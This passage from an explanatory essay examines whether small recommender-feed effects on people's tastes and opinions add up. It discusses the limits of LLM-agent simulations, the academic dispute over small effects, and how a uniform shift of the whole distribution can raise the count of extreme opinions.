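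An exposure effect in such agents is not evidence of one in people. Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of people coming to like songs they hear repeatedly, and probably many accounts of Zajonc's experiments. An agent that rates a film more highly after repeated exposure may be reproducing those descriptions. Its memory also adds earlier encounters with the film to the prompt, so the higher rating may be a response to the prompt's wording. Even if an agent matches a person's past ratings, its ratings may not change as the person's would after a hundred more recommendations.

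Language models tend to be too positive, so Bougie and Watanabe also had to correct the agents' behaviour by instructing each one to be not picky, moderately picky or extremely picky. When an effect depends on such settings, its size in the simulation is weak evidence of its size in people. Running more agents would not help, because they all share one underlying model and its errors. Simulations like this can help engineers find faults in a recommender before release, but measuring whether shifts in people's tastes accumulate still requires studying people.

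### The dispute over small effects

Researchers lack measurements over years, so they disagree about how much a small effect in a short experiment matters. In *Small Effects* (2022), Götz and colleagues drew on genetics to argue that complex psychological phenomena have many causes, each probably with a small effect. They concluded that journals that demand large effects reward inflated results and overlook real ones. According to a critical reply, *Are small effects the indispensable foundation for a cumulative psychological science*, Götz and colleagues also claimed that small effects become meaningful at scale and over time. The reply calls the analogy with genetics misleading and argues that journals reward statistical significance, not large effects.

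In their response, *Not all effects are indispensable* (2023), Anvari and colleagues agree that researchers should not dismiss an effect because it falls below an arbitrary threshold, but they worry that the field now treats every small effect as important. They found that 31 of 48 citations of Götz and colleagues were used to justify an effect's importance, and that none of the citing articles considered arguments against its importance. Outside the laboratory, some forces amplify an effect while others counteract it, often at the same time. Anvari and colleagues therefore want researchers who say an effect matters to give reasons that others can check.

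Habituation and competing influences both counteract curated repetition. The gain of 2.6 SD in a year requires every weekly push to go in the same direction. If friends, news and rival apps compete with the feed so that each push of 0.05 SD is equally likely to go either way, a person would typically end the year only about 0.36 SD from where she started (0.05 × √52), even with full retention. With 80% retention, the figure is 0.08 SD. A feed that consistently favours one genre or party would have a larger effect, but both its advocates and its critics need to show that its influence is consistent.

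Götz and colleagues make a stronger case that small shifts add up across people than that they add up over time. We can multiply a small shift by the number of people exposed without assuming anything about forgetting, provided the platform keeps the exposure going and the shift is similar in other users. Multiplying it by the number of weeks assumes that each week's shift lasts and that nothing offsets it.

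### Many people slightly, or a few people greatly

When everyone's opinions shift slightly, it can look as if a few people's opinions have changed a lot. Suppose opinions on some issue follow a bell curve, and a feed moves everyone up by 0.12 SD, the effect of turning on X's algorithm. The share of people more than 3 SD above the original average rises from about 13 in 10,000 to 20 in 10,000. On a platform with 100 million users, that is roughly 64,000 more people with extreme opinions, but all of them were already close to the 3 SD threshold and moved only slightly. A growing number of extremists is therefore weak evidence that a feed can turn a moderate into an extremist.

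The same average could also result from large changes in a small share of users. If 4% of users shifted by 3 SD and everyone else did not change, the average shift would again be 0.12 SD. A report of the average alone would not reveal how much the feed had changed that 4%.

A uniform shift leaves the standard deviation of opinions unchanged, whereas large shifts in a random 4% of users would raise it by about 16%. In groups of about 600, like the two that started on X's chronological feed, chance differences in the standard deviation are usually only about 4%. Researchers could therefore look for such a minority in experiments of that size by comparing the spread of answers as well as the averages.
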